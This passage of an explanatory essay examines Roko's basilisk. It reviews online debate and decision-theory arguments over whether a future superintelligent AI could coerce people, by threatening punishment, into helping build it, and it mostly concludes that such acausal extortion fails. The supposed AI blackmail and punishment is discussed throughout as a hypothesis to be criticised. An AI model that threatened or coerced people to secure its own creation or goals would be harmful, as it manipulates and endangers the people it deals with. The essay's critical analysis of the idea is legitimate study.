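Even someone who could read the AI's policy might not contribute. In his angry first reply to Roko, Yudkowsky said there was an obvious equilibrium in which agents accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail. He admitted that nobody had yet proved this formally. An older version of LessWrong's *Roko's Basilisk* adds that nobody had proved that any logical decision theory gives in to blackmail, either. It suggests that if TDT or UDT did give in, this would be a reason to doubt that it was the right theory.

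AI Alignment Forum's *Roko's Basilisk* connects the argument with Yudkowsky's writing on commitment races. He called agents that threaten to bring about the opposite of what their targets want "utility function inverters". He thought sane agents should try to get rid of them, without copying their methods, because nobody wants to live in a world full of them. An AI that made such threats might therefore make enemies of other powerful agents.

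In an older LessWrong discussion, one reader doubted that people could protect themselves by resolving to refuse, because they would have to do so before working out what the AI was going to do, and people are bad at binding their later selves. But the same reader noted that human limitations may also protect people. Someone who never follows the argument to its end won't give in, whatever the AI's policy is. To the AI, a person who refuses on principle is no different from one who has never heard of the argument or thinks it is silly, and punishing any of them would bring a loss and no gain.

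People who could read the policy might also do the opposite of what the AI wanted, like Roko's mob with pitchforks. If a policy of punishing lowered the share of people who contribute from 29 to 25 percent, the AI would lose 2 per person in contributions before it had punished anyone. Promising rewards instead would avoid this. B can't reward A in the contribution game, but a superintelligent AI presumably could reward people. Its promises would be no easier to check than its threats, though, because it would have no more reason to reward people afterwards than to punish them.

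### Rival AIs

A person who wanted to obey would also have to know which AI to obey. Suppose one possible AI would punish people who didn't help build it, and a rival would punish people who helped build the first. Suppose also that A assigns probability *p* to the first punishment and *p*′ to the second, and that either would lower A's payoff by *H*. Contributing is then better only if (*p* − *p*′) × *H* is greater than 10.

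For example, let *H* be 3,000 and *p* be 2 percent. If A ignores the rival, the expected loss from refusing is 60, so A should contribute. If A puts the chance of the rival at 1.8 percent, contributing reduces the expected loss from punishment by only 6, which is less than the 10 that A gives up to contribute.

Participants in the recent thread suggested many other possibilities, including an AI that punishes people for wasting time on this subject and one that rewards them for it with ice cream. They compared the argument to Pascal's mugging, a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A mugger asks Pascal for money and promises in return to use magic powers to give him 1,000 quadrillion years of happy life. Pascal thinks this very unlikely but finds that the size of the reward outweighs the low probability. One participant said Pascal should also consider that the mugger might be a malevolent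 magician who will do the reverse. If this is about as likely, the two possibilities cancel out and Pascal should keep his money.

Another participant pointed out that giving in to one threat can invite others. If people obey whichever possible AI makes the most extreme demands, other AIs have a reason to threaten them too, to counter its influence. Someone who ignores all such demands gives no AI that reason to make threats.

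### Critch's account of norms

The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Raemon quotes at length, thinks people have focused too much on dealings between just two agents. In the usual story, one civilisation simulates another, which simulates the first simulating it, and so on. Critch argues that short proofs would take far less computation, because agents can use them to reason about each other without an endless series of simulations.

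He illustrates this with Payor's lemma. Let *x* be the statement that everyone follows some norm. Suppose we can prove that *x* is true whenever it is provable that the existence of a proof of *x* implies *x*. Then we can prove *x* itself in six lines. Agents who each decide whether to follow a norm by looking for such an argument could therefore all end up following it.

Critch expects agents to use this kind of reasoning to settle on norms that apply to many of them at once. They could also refuse certain kinds of trade altogether, as countries do in an embargo. He thinks respect for boundaries, such as getting someone's consent before entering their home, is a likely norm. Blackmail would seem to violate it. An AI considering a threat against one group of people would then have to think about how all the other agents would respond.

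This suggests that extortion would be less common, but doesn't guarantee it. Critch himself strongly suspects that AIs wouldn't automatically discover and obey such norms. One commenter was more sceptical, arguing that people respect each other's boundaries partly because those who are wronged can fight back, and that humans may not be able to fight back against a much more powerful AI.

### Whether rough knowledge would be enough

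The fullest recent defence of the argument comes from the LessWrong user Horosphere, who asked other users for a strong reason to dismiss acausal extortion and followed up with *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* on 26 April 2026. In a comment under that post, Horosphere said they had asked the question "a few months ago", so the thread probably dates from late 2025 or early 2026. They have since withdrawn many of their comments.

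On rival AIs, Horosphere replied that the probabilities need not cancel. Nothing makes Pascal's mugger more likely to be kind than cruel, but almost any AI would prefer to exist, so it is more likely to want help with its creation than to want people to prevent it. This is a fair objection to the claim that the possibilities cancel exactly. But an AI that wants to exist may still have no interest in punishing people afterwards. Every rival would also want to exist, and anything that makes one more likely makes the others less likely.

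Horosphere suggested that the rivals might agree on a common demand, since logical decision theories are supposed to help agents cooperate. An opponent replied that AIs without human values would probably differ as much from each other as from AIs with human values, so there is no reason to expect them to form a single alliance. AIs that were good at cooperating could also agree not to waste resources on punishing anyone.

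Horosphere thought that responding to the threat would almost certainly change the probability of something significant by more than one in 1,000. Another participant put the chance of being punished at about one in ten billion, give or take a factor of 100. Neither had a method that the other accepted. If the imagined punishment is bad enough, even the lower figure could make contributing look worthwhile, but the same is true of any other invented threat, so a person can't use this kind of calculation to decide which threat to act on.

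Horosphere's more important reply is that people may not need to know much about the AI. We can't predict the moves of Stockfish, a chess program far better than any human, but we can be confident that it values a queen more than a pawn. Similarly, Horosphere argued that most of a superintelligent mind has no bearing on whether it would punish people, and that the only reasoning that matters is simple enough for a human to follow. Critch's norms also depend on agents being able to predict each other from short arguments.

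The chess comparison works because a queen is more useful than a pawn to almost anyone trying to win, people have watched Stockfish play, and the program has no incentive to mislead us. By contrast, decision theorists disagree about whether to punish someone for a past refusal, and nobody has seen a superintelligent AI make that choice. The AI would also benefit from people expecting punishment, whatever it decides. Critch's short proofs have the same limitation, because a proof about what an agent will do depends on assumptions about how that agent reasons, and we have no way to check them.

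Horosphere also considered whether the AI could think through the human's argument in a sealed-off part of its mind and then ignore the result. Their answer was that the same logic determines both what is rational for the AI and what a human should conclude about it. So if the AI can rationally ignore the argument, any human who found it convincing must have made a mistake. This seems right, but it doesn't help the argument. It would be a reason to think that a person who reasoned perfectly could predict what the AI will do, but it leaves open whether the AI will punish anyone.

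Horosphere acknowledges in the post that each answer might be self-supporting, like the two Nash equilibria of the contribution game, but thinks the one with punishment is more likely because many people are seriously worried about the threat. However, they would be just as worried if the AI were never going to punish anyone, so their worry doesn't give it a reason to punish.

Horosphere objected that Critch's norms might not include humans. We don't bargain with animals over how we treat them, because they can't take part in the argument, and a superintelligent AI might see us the same way. This is a serious worry about how AIs might treat people in general, but it makes the threat less plausible. If humans can't follow the AI's reasoning well enough to share its norms, they probably can't predict its policy either, and the AI would gain nothing by threatening them.

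### When thinking about it makes things worse

Thinking about the argument for a long time, or being very afraid of it, doesn't give anyone access to the AI's real decision, though some people worry that they have already thought about it too much to be safe. One participant in the thread remarked that someone who had done nothing resembling mathematics was nowhere close to the necessary knowledge, and that the AI would know this.

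Raemon reports that about once a month a new user comes to LessWrong worried about acausal extortion, and that further explanation rarely satisfies them. They tend to find another special case that nobody has addressed, and looking for an answer keeps the anxiety going. He says that if thinking about such threats carried some risk, that would be a reason to stop, and if it doesn't, there is little to gain by continuing. He suggests that people think about something else, look after their sleep and exercise, and talk to a friend. Someone who can't stop worrying may benefit from seeing a therapist or psychiatrist. He says he knows about 100 people who take the theory of acausal trade seriously and aren't worried about extortion.

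### What would have to be true

The argument fails for people as they are because they cannot predict the AI's policy well enough for their choices to depend on it. To do so, someone would need the AI's actual code, or an early design that reliably determined how it would later decide. They would also have to understand the part that deals with punishment well enough to tell an AI that would punish from one that only appeared to. The AI, in turn, would need good reason to believe that this person could make this prediction and would respond by contributing.

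Two AIs that can inspect each other's code might come much closer to meeting these conditions. A commenter on Raemon's post agreed that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worried that human ignorance would no longer be a protection once advanced AI exists. An AI could still refuse to give in, but whether it does may depend on how people designed it to make decisions.

One of Horosphere's critics suggested a way to study this without waiting for superintelligent AI. Researchers could write a program that tries to maximise its utility and reasons its way to the belief that it is being blackmailed. They could then check each step of the reasoning, including whether the program had good grounds for thinking the blackmailer exists and for caring about this blackmailer more than any other it could have imagined.
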